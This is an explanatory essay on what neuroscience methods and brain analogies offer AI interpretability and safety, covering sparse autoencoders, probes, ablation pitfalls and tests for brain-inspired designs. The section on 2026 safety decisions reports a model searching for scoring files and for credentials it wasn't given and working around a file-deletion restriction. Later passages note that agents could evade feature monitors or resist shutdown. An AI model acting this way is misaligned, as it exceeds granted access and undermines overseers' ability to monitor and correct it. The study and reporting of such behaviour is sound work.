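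BIRD also worked to some extent when the student was 25 times larger than the teacher. This matters for safety because developers may want to use small, well-tested models to train powerful ones. But Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested it on common corruptions, not attacks designed to fool a network. With small language models, it helped on one set of questions, had mixed effects on a second and had no effect on a third. Pogoncheff and Beyeler hope to extend it to traits such as honesty, but haven't tested that. They warn that a student could also copy a teacher's harmful traits.

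Leading commercial models don't appear to use a simulated visual cortex or to be trained on neural recordings, although their developers publish too little about image processing for outsiders to be sure. Either method would protect only against attacks that use images, and many attacks on LLMs use words, such as a harmful request disguised as an ordinary task.

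## Have neuroscience methods helped people see inside AI models?

Engineers who copy a circuit or a drive from the brain have to assume that it will do the same job in a machine, but researchers who borrow only neuroscientists' methods of study do not. They use these methods for interpretability, or working out how an AI model produces its answers. They can check their findings on the model itself, for example by altering something inside it and seeing whether its answers change as predicted. The fourth link, from a computation in the brain to the same benefit in an artificial system, therefore matters much less. A method could mislead neuroscientists about the brain and still work on an AI model, or work on the brain and mislead researchers about a model.

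### Sparse coding

One of the most widely used methods borrowed from neuroscience began as a theory of the visual cortex. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether simple cells, the stripe detectors that Hubel and Wiesel found, let the brain describe any natural image by activating only a few cells from a large set.

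They represented a small patch of an image, I, as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by the activity aᵢ of one unit. Leaving out a scaling constant, their program minimised

cost = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over all pixels. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is higher when activity is spread over many units, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

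Suppose a patch has two pixels with values of 3 and 4, and three units have the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two units can reproduce the patch exactly with activities of 3 and 4. The third can do so alone with an activity of 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. If S is the absolute value and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single unit, so the single unit is the better solution. Lowering its activity to 4.95 slightly reduces the sum of the error and the penalty, because the penalty falls by 0.005 and the error rises by only 0.0025. This version of the penalty therefore makes activities a little too low, which engineers later had to correct.

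Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest. The program found the best activities for each patch and adjusted the patterns after every 100 patches. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had become short stripes, each with its own position, orientation and width. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, had produced patterns that spread across the whole patch.

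The match with real cells was good but not exact. The learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice for simple cells, and the model didn't explain why some cells prefer one direction of movement. Olshausen and Field also thought that several similar algorithms could probably produce the same result, so the match doesn't show that the cortex minimises this function. Engineers looking for a tool can ignore that question. It is more useful to them that the program correctly recovered the patterns in a test on artificial images made from known patterns.

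### From images to language models

A single unit in an LLM often responds to several unrelated things, so labelling units one by one explains little. This may be because the model represents more concepts than it has units, using a pattern of activity across many units for each concept. If only a few concepts matter at any moment, sparse coding is a natural way to find them, because it can learn more patterns than there are pixels or units. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) explores this case for the visual cortex. In 2021 Bruno Olshausen, who co-wrote that paper, used this kind of method to study a transformer with Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun.

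The version that became popular is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common form of its loss:

loss = average of ‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z), where z = f(h)

Here h is the activity of the model's units at one point, and the encoder f turns it into a list of feature activities, z. Each column of D is the pattern for one feature, b is a constant, and Ω is the sparsity penalty. This is the function that Olshausen and Field minimized, with units in place of pixels. The main difference is that the encoder calculates the feature activities in one step, which is faster but less accurate than the original program's search for the best ones for each image. Instead of using a penalty, which makes the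 activities too low, some later designs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in various languages, or included a picture of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model's answers brought up the bridge where it was irrelevant, and some identified the model as the bridge. The feature therefore influenced the model's output as well as responding to its input. Neuroscience deserves credit for this method because its theory came first and supplied the method's objective.

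### Simpler methods often do better

In 2025 several teams tested whether sparse autoencoders could outperform simpler tools on practical tasks. The simpler tool was usually a linear probe, which detects something, such as a harmful request, from a weighted sum of the model's unit activities, with weights learned from labelled examples.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that used autoencoder features with baseline probes under four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal numbers of examples in each category, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The probes that used autoencoder features did worse on average in all four. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team recalls that they had wanted the autoencoders to win, but promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong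 baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, including prompts disguised in ways that were absent from the probes' training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. A probe that used a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new disguises. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction lacked relevant information. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders.

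Defenders of autoencoders can reply that a probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect, while an autoencoder can reveal something nobody thought to look for. In one small example, Smith and colleagues learned from autoencoder features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have relied on that difference instead of on harm. The researchers corrected the data before comparing the methods, which may have helped the linear probes. But Kantamneni's team found that simpler methods could detect such flaws too. Harmful intent may also be a mixture of many concepts inside the model, in which case no small set of correct features would capture it.

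A more serious problem is that nobody has a list of an LLM's true features to compare with the autoencoder's. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made such a list for artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. But recovery depends heavily on the settings. In another artificial test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, it was 98.4% when the autoencoder kept 20 active features and 23.4% when it kept 50. The method can therefore work very well with the right settings, but nobody knows the right settings for an LLM.

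### The dead salmon

A method might also find meaningful features where none exist. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to depend on the photographs. This happened because a scan measures thousands of points. If researchers test 10,000 points and accept a 5% false alarm rate at each, they should expect about 500 false alarms unless they correct for the number of tests.

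*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has similar problems. For example, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produced apparently interpretable features from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve this, because results can be far better than chance and still no better than those from a random network.

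The paper therefore proposes running the same analysis on many copies of the network with randomised weights. The p-value, a measure of how easily such networks could match the real result, is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper applies the test to linear probes, using 100 random networks each time.

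| What the probe predicted | Model | Comparison with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive | BERT | No layer was significantly better, though all beat guessing |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
| Where a named place is | Pythia-160m | The final layers were clearly better |

Random networks score well partly because the words are informative. A review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and random layers pass some of that information along. The result for reviews therefore shows that the probe couldn't separate what BERT had learned from what was already in the words, but not that BERT ignores sentiment. The result for places shows that the test can also support a claim. The paper exempts exploratory work from this kind of testing, and many defenders of sparse autoencoders now recommend them for exploration.

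### Lesions and single cells

Neuroscientists learned much of what they know about brain areas by studying what people and animals could no longer do after damage to them. They also recorded single cells while varying what an animal saw, and named the cells after whatever made them fire. AI researchers similarly ablate parts of a model to see what it can no longer do, and label a unit or feature by the inputs that activate it most.

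The label researchers give a unit depends on which inputs they try. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed that a single unit in BERT could seem to stand for one simple concept when it didn't, because the sentences that most strongly activated it suggested different concepts in different collections of text. Similarly, a brain cell that responds to round objects could seem to prefer faces if the experimenter never tested other round objects, such as oranges. A label is more trustworthy if it also predicts which new inputs will leave the unit inactive, including inputs that look like good matches.

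Ablation can miss a part that matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Units A and B both copy an input X, and the output is on if either unit is on. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so someone who removed one unit at a time would conclude that the output needs neither. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour would find A alone or B alone, and either could pass for the whole explanation. But turning A on while X is off turns the output on, which an explanation involving only B doesn't predict. LLMs have similar backups, and when researchers remove a part that the model was using, other parts sometimes compensate.

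Interventions can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Makelov and colleagues found that an edit to a model's activity could change its answer by waking up a route that the model wasn't using before the edit. With sparse autoencoders, a careless edit also removes whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Researchers can avoid this by changing the original activity only by the difference between the edited and unedited features:

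h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Raising a feature's activity from 2 to 5 adds three times its pattern to h and changes nothing else. The result may still be a combination of activities the model would never produce by itself.

### The microprocessor

It is hard to tell how badly these methods mislead neuroscientists, because nobody knows the right answer for a brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore tried standard analyses on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. A nearly identical version ran an early Atari games console. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

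The researchers first removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when removed. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and no part of the chip is dedicated to Donkey Kong, but a careless researcher might conclude from these results that one of the transistors is specific to that game.

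Recording single transistors was no more helpful. A few responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting it. Average activity in parts of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brains, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation. A method for inferring which regions influence others found some real connections but missed one component's influence on the chip's registers (its small, fast memories) when the chip was running the game Pitfall. Another method correctly identified the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory but didn't explain how the chip works.

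Unlimited data didn't solve these problems. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes per second, but none of the analyses recovered the organisation that engineering students learn, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders and registers carry out instructions one after another.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too far from their results, since a brain differs from a chip in many ways. They studied the chip only while games were starting up, and think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been doing a single operation, such as addition. Researchers can set up such a test more easily with an LLM than with an animal, by giving the model thousands of prompts that differ in one respect.

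### What full access adds

People who study AI models can record every unit, while a neuroscientist usually records a tiny fraction of an animal's neurons. AI researchers can also read every weight and repeat a run exactly with one number changed. They can intervene as often as they like without injuring anything, and compare the model with versions that have random weights or are only partly trained.

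Jonas and Kording had most of these advantages too, and still didn't recover how the chip works. Full access doesn't give researchers the right explanation, but it makes wrong ones much easier to reject. In the example with units A and B, one further intervention was enough. But a large network may have backups that work only in some situations, so researchers may not know which intervention to try. They are still much better placed than neuroscientists, because once they think of an explanation, they can test it within hours.

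### Safety decisions in 2026

Developers have begun to use these methods while training and auditing their most capable models. The most detailed account is Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. They regularly sampled records of the model's training and flagged those in which one of these features was unusually active. Software removed uninteresting cases, such as fiction about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

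In one flagged episode, the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored, and a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, the model had to delete files but lacked the tool to do so because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as it planned this. The label drew attention to an episode that could have taught the model to ignore an implied restriction, but it doesn't show that the model felt guilt.

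Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed, so interpretability affected safety decisions. Anthropic never used the features directly as a training signal. That seems wise, since a model trained to suppress a feature might learn to misbehave without activating it.

The same report shows why labels need testing. In one session, an early version of the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given, and an "unsafe and risky code" feature was active. When the feature was amplified, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then went about the task in an ordinary way. An engineer relying on the label alone might have expected amplification to increase the searching.

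A newer method is also trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity, but it represents that activity in ordinary language instead of a list of sparse features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe another model's activity in words and a second to recreate the activity from the description. Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in Russian. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them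 by other means.

All this evidence comes from the developer, and it doesn't show how many problems the methods missed or whether reading the transcripts would have revealed the same ones. Some kinds of internal monitoring don't need sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues expect linear probes to be useful for monitoring leading models with little compute, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes using internal signals to decide when to pass a question to another system instead of returning the model's answer.

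Interpretability has had less visible influence on the largest decisions. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's capabilities, especially in hacking. When it released the next model of that class in June 2026, it again cited capabilities as its reason for offering a general version with extra safeguards and a less restricted one for a few trusted partners. Later that year, in its report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing what its models had done in cybersecurity tests.

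## When is an inference from brain to AI sound?

Researchers who borrow a method from neuroscience can check it on the AI model. But when they use a finding about the brain to predict how an AI system will behave, they are usually reasoning by analogy, often about a system that nobody has built yet. Philosophers have studied when such reasoning deserves trust, partly by looking at medicine, where researchers also study one kind of system to learn about another.

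### The case against analogies

Some critics think people should largely stop using analogies to argue about the risks of AI. People have compared AI with nuclear weapons, an engineered virus, an alien species and a baby chimpanzee that may grow up to maul its keeper. The critics object that people choose comparisons that suit their conclusions. Comparing AI with a golden retriever, another animal that people raise, would suggest a much safer future. The critics also object that a vivid analogy can leave listeners with a detailed picture of AI without giving them a reason to believe it. They prefer arguments about how AI systems are built, trained and used.

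Comparisons with people are open to the same objection. Evolution favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception, so some infer that a trained AI may not want what its training rewarded. Someone else could compare training to a child's upbringing, which often passes on the parents' values, and reach the opposite conclusion.

Defenders of analogies reply that nobody can observe future AI systems, so any forecast about them relies on some comparison. Projecting current trends forward, for example, assumes that future systems will resemble present ones. An explicit analogy at least lets listeners see and dispute the comparison. It can also show that an outcome is possible, which takes much less evidence than showing that it is likely. This reply is fair, but people still need a way to tell good comparisons from bad ones.

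### Similarities that matter

An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two systems and concludes that a further feature of one is also present in the other. More similarities do not always make the argument better, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives examples. Being the same colour follows the same logical rules for swans as being the same length does for line segments. For instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

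Extra similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. For example, the microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes are evidence that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica resembles present-day Mars more than ancient Mars, which was warmer. But the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars, because cold makes it harder for life to survive.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good analogy. The two systems must have observable similarities. In the better-known system, the shared features must be causally related to the feature we want to infer in the other. The systems must not be known to differ in anything essential to that causal relation. Suppose people with a certain brain rhythm lie less. An engineer who gives an AI the same rhythm can expect honesty only if the rhythm helps to make people honest. If calm people just happen to have the rhythm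 and lie less, copying it may achieve nothing.

According to the encyclopedia, Hesse's conditions are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed objects attracted laboratory electricity, so he suggested they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal relation between the twelve properties and the attraction, but he had good reason to test the idea.

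The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore proposes a more flexible test. In the better-known system, the shared features must be clearly connected to the feature being inferred, whether by a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the other system, with no critical difference to prevent it. A safety design, though, needs a causal connection, because the engineer plans to install one feature in order to get another, and correlations often break when someone does this. For example, image networks that relied on medium-fine detail were harder to fool, but training networks to rely on it didn't make them more robust.

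The philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each analogy depends on particular facts about the systems it compares. Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formal rule exists. Any standards for arguments from brains to AI will therefore require judgment about particular cases.

What the analogy is supposed to establish also matters. "Plausible" can mean that a claim is fairly probable or only that it is worth investigating. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine as treatments for spasms. One of them made mice curl their tails into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed he was right. The curled tails were reason enough to run those tests, but not to start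 treating patients without them.

### Rats, mice and people

Medicine also has a more specific problem, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers study rats because they can't do certain experiments on people. But to know that rats are a good model for people, they seem to need to know how the process works in people, in which case they wouldn't need the rats. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains why Steel rejects simply assuming that a result carries over unless someone knows of a relevant difference. Under that rule, researchers who knew less about either species would know of fewer differences, so they could extrapolate more freely.

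Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the stages of a process in the animal, then compare the two species only at stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. If any earlier difference would show up at a later stage, comparing the later stage is enough.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers didn't find this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get more cancer, but this could have another cause, and exposing people to test this would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, and even faster in mice. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, but rats and people did not. The poison also caused the same type of mutation in living rats and in human cells in the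 laboratory. Rats were therefore the better model for people. A comparison of only the first phase would have missed the difference that protects mice.

Brains and AI systems differ in almost every respect, so listing their differences does little to show whether an inference from brain to AI is sound. The differences most likely to matter are in what shapes a mechanism during learning and what the system can do to that mechanism afterwards. For example, a mouse can't rewrite the cells that make it care for pups, but an AI agent with access to its own software might be able to change its equivalent of those cells.

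Steel also discusses interventions that change the system they are meant to improve. A government irrigation project let farmers in a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first this helped everyone, including poor villagers who worked for wages. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they rented combine harvesters and hired fewer people. They also had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had secured them workers. Even an accurate account of the old village economy could have failed to predict this. Similarly, adding a brain-like brake to an AI changes which actions earn reward, and the AI may learn to get around the brake with further training.

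### One function, many mechanisms

Two systems can also do the same thing in different ways, which philosophers call multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the classic example, since very different physical states could presumably all be pain. Philosophers disagree about how often this happens. Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, want to use scientific evidence to determine whether particular mental processes have several different mechanisms.

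*A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI* (Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which different circuits produced the same network activity. It also points out that some features of the brain may be due to the limits of living tissue and not to good computation. An engineer who copied every feature would also copy any workarounds for those limits. For example, neurons communicate in brief electrical spikes, but a computer may not need spikes because copper carries signals better than cell membranes do.

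Multiple realisability, the idea that different mechanisms can do the same job, is a strong objection to the claim that AI *needs* some part of the brain. It is a weaker objection to the claim that adding the part would *help*, which can be true even if other mechanisms would bring the same benefit. That second claim may still be false, because the part might behave differently in a machine.

### Do hard tasks force the same solution?

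The opposing argument is that fewer kinds of network can do a task as it gets harder. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this the contravariance principle. Many kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, so a network that does this may have little in common with a brain. Far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories, so those that can are more likely to resemble the visual system. Similarly, several lineages of swimming animals evolved fins independently.

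Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, so A can't have more solutions than B. But A's solutions may still be very different from each other. For example, every number that satisfies x² = 4 also satisfies x² ≤ 4. The harder problem has only two solutions, −2 and 2, but they are as far apart as any two solutions to the easier one.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) partly fills this gap with theorems about artificial networks. In the paper, two networks match weakly if a linear formula converts one network's activity in a layer into the other's, and strongly if their individual units correspond one to one, apart from scaling.

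A small example shows how a weak match can imply a strong one. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose two units in one network have inputs p and q, and two units in another have p + q and p − q. A linear formula converts one pair of inputs into the other. But no linear formula converts one pair of outputs into the other, because the first network's outputs bend where p or q is 0, and the second network's bend where p + q or p − q is 0. So if the networks match weakly both before and after this step, and the next layer uses the units, the units must match individually.

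Yamins and Nayebi turn this into a minimum:

share of matching units ≥ m/d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the fewest that any network of that design can use and still perform the task well enough. If a layer has 800 units and the task requires at least 600, at least 75% of the layer's units must match. According to a second theorem, two networks that match weakly at the output almost always match strongly in the earlier layers. This theorem applies only to minimal networks, which are roughly those with no redundant units.

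Yamins and Nayebi conclude that for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably "mathematically inevitable". The theorems are proved, but they leave open whether brains and trained networks are minimal, and whether training tends to produce the rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that evolution favours minimal brains because unneeded parts use energy. Cao and Yamins also list cases in which convergence fails. Evolution may have settled on one of several good solutions by accident, or limits on growth and energy that don't apply to a computer may have shaped the brain.

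Convergence is therefore the better guide to abilities that brains and AI both need for the same hard task, while multiple realisability is the better assumption when the task is easy or the feature comes from biological history. The latter assumption also suits most safety properties, because a system can usually do its job with or without them. Convergence might lead AI to understand people roughly as people understand one another, without making it honest with them. It would apply to honesty only if few networks could succeed in training without being honest.

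### Seven tests

These arguments and the record of earlier attempts suggest seven tests for a claim that a mechanism from the brain would make AI safer.

| Test | Evidence that would pass it |
|---|---|
| The finding is secure | Independent laboratories get the same result from a selective intervention, using large enough samples |
| The computation is precise enough to build | Two teams working only from the description build components that respond alike to new inputs |
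| The computation causes the safety property in animals or people | Disrupting it makes them less careful, honest or kind but leaves their other abilities intact |
| The AI learns under similar conditions and pressures | Whatever maintains the mechanism in animals has a counterpart in training, or the mechanism works without it |
| It beats a matched baseline | The system is safer than an ordinary one with the same size, data, computation and tuning, and loses its advantage when researchers remove the mechanism |
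| It survives optimisation and attack | The benefit remains after long training for other rewards and against attackers who know how the mechanism works |
| It survives at greater scale | The benefit holds across several sizes of model, including sizes larger than the one its designers worked with |

Unlike the equation for temporal-difference learning, "self-control" would fail the precision test, because two teams could build completely different things from that word. The saturated image networks seemed to beat their baseline easily but failed under an attack designed for them, so a good result on one test can't substitute for a different one.

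Researchers need to test a mechanism in at least three sizes of model to see a trend with scale. Suppose a mechanism cuts harmful answers by 10 percentage points in a model with 1 billion weights, by 6 in one with 10 billion and by 2 in one with 100 billion. The mechanism helps at every size tested, but if the trend continues, it will have no benefit at 1 trillion.

The number of these tests a claim must pass depends on which of the four uses of neuroscience it involves. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* distinguishes analogies that make predictions from those that supply concepts, and predictions need much more support.

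| Use of neuroscience | Tests it needs |
|---|---|
| An idea to try | Precise enough to build, then a matched baseline once someone has built it |
| A design recommendation | All seven, although strong results from the last three can make up for weak evidence about the brain |
| A forecast about future AI | The first four, plus engineering evidence that developers will build such systems |
| A method for studying AI | A comparison with simpler methods and with random networks, plus survival under optimisation if developers train the model against it |

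If a forecast doesn't concern safety, the causal test applies to whatever behaviour it predicts.

### What four uncertain links amount to

A design recommendation based only on brain research depends on all four links between the finding and the machine. If each link has a 70% chance of holding and the links are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. That chance could be as high as 70% if the links tend to hold or fail together, as they may when the same careful research supports all four, or as low as zero if they tend to fail in different cases.

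Someone can also cheat with this calculation by splitting an argument into more steps and giving each one 70%, which makes the result too low. If a 70% link is split into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 84%, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. Multiplying 70% seven times for the seven tests would be wrong for the same reason, since the tests overlap a great deal.

The 24% is the chance that this particular argument holds all the way through. It would be a mistake to conclude that the design has a 76% chance of failing, since it may work for some other reason:

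chance it works = chance the chain holds + chance the chain breaks × chance it works anyway

If the design would still work in 30% of the cases where a step in the inference fails, its chance of working is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.3, or about 47%, and its chance of failing is about 53%.

Testing a design directly can raise confidence in it more than strengthening one link in the chain. Raising one link from 70% to 95% would increase the chance that the chain holds to about 33%, and the chance that the design works from 47% to 53%. Researchers could instead test the design against a matched baseline. If the experiment gives a good result 80% of the time when the design works and 20% of the time when it doesn't, a good result would raise the chance that the design works from 47% to about 78%.

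### A body sense for AI

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), a team in Los Angeles, made a new argument of this kind in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They argued that AI models that handle text and images lack "internal embodiment", a continuous sense of their own internal state, like the sense people have of hunger, temperature and fatigue. The team's paper in *Neuron* received wider coverage in spring 2026, including in McNulty's (2026) *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*.

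The safety claim is clearest in UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*. Kadambi calls the human body "a kind of built-in safety system" because it registers when a person is uncertain or exhausted. Marco Iacoboni, a senior author, says that AI without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently.

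Basic findings about how the brain monitors and regulates the body are fairly well established. The paper also relies on mirror neurons to explain how people understand one another, but the evidence for that explanation is much weaker.

Its main evidence that AI lacks something important comes from images of about a dozen dots marking the joints of a human body. One version of Google's Gemini described the dots as a constellation. Other versions did much better, but every model in that comparison made errors when the image was turned by 20 degrees. UCLA Health says people succeed because of "a lifetime of bodily experience", yet it also says that newborns, whose only such experience is moving in the womb, recognise these figures. The Gemini versions that did better had no body either, and Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better designs to fix many such failures. The dot tests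 therefore provide little evidence that a body sense is necessary and no evidence about safety.

The computation can be specified precisely enough to build. In a simple version, an agent has an energy level, a target level and a drive equal to the square of the difference between them. Its reward is the amount by which its drive falls. Suppose the target is 10, the agent is at 10 and its partner is at 4. If the agent gives the partner one unit of energy, its own drive rises from 0 to 1, so it loses 1 point of reward. The partner's drive falls from 36 to 25, but this doesn't affect the agent's reward. If engineers add half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, the agent gains 5.5 points and loses 1, so sharing earns it a net reward of 4.5 points.

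The example shows why the causal test matters. Kadambi and colleagues cite simulations in which a body sense alone wasn't enough to make agents helpful. The agents helped each other only when their internal states were coupled, and engineers could also write that coupling into an ordinary reward without simulating hunger.

It is also unclear which internal states the AI should have. The paper mentions energy, thermal stress and arousal, while the UCLA account mentions uncertainty, processing load and confidence. A signal for uncertainty could well make AI safer, but an AI doesn't need anything like a body to have one. Engineers already measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy and correct mismatches.

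Passing the causal test in people would require showing that changing someone's sense of their own body makes them more honest or careful. Ordinary experience suggests that it could also make them less so. People with normal bodies often make overconfident mistakes, and others have long used hunger, pain and fear to manipulate them.

The learning conditions differ too. A person can't stop needing food, but an AI's energy level is a number in software. An agent that can change that number can satisfy its drive without doing anything useful. The paper also proposes testing whether agents keep their internal state stable even when this conflicts with their task. An agent that learned to do this would have a reason to resist being switched off, so the proposal might make it less willing to accept correction.

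Kadambi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to this kind of model. The closest engineering evidence they describe is that small networks classify images better when they also learn to predict their own internal activity, which is a gain in ability rather than safety. A fair experiment would compare a model that has internal states with a matched baseline that has the same number of extra signals unrelated to its condition. Researchers would then train both further and see whether any difference in honesty or caution remained.

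The proposal is reasonable to try, especially the signals for uncertainty and the tests of whether agents respond to one another's distress. But Kadambi and colleagues also say internal embodiment is "required" for AI to behave well towards others. The evidence doesn't support this, and multiple realisability is a good reason to doubt it.

### Would the standards block good ideas?

Strict standards might have discouraged useful guesses. Fukushima built his neocognitron on an account of the visual cortex that he knew was incomplete, and it helped lead to modern image recognition. But he was trying out an idea, which only has to be clear enough to build. This objection to strict standards is stronger for large research programmes, such as mapping a whole brain, because someone has to pay for them long before the findings are secure. Funders can still support a programme that will probably fail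 if success would be valuable enough, but they shouldn't describe its hoped-for results as established.

Unchecked guesses can also waste researchers' time. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and spent years searching the light for the frequency patterns this would produce. Quantum mechanics later provided a completely different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched if researchers start to produce data that fit it. Supporters of a brain-inspired design can reduce this risk by saying beforehand which result would make them give it up.

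### Are engineering tests enough?

Engineering tests are mostly what matters for judging an AI's abilities, because developers can measure abilities directly and a design that works is useful wherever it came from. Tests alone are less convincing for rare and serious harms. If an AI agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by a standard 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an agent that did a million tasks a day would cause about 300 disasters daily. Even that limit holds only if the agent behaves the same way in real use as it does in tests.

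Engineers also have to decide how to build systems more capable than any they can test. They then face the extrapolator's circle, with today's models standing in for future systems as rats stand in for humans. Knowing why a mechanism works would help them judge whether it will keep working, and brain research could in principle explain why. An explanation based on the AI model itself would usually be better, because it would only have to carry over from a smaller model to a larger one, while an explanation based on the brain would also have to carry over to a machine.
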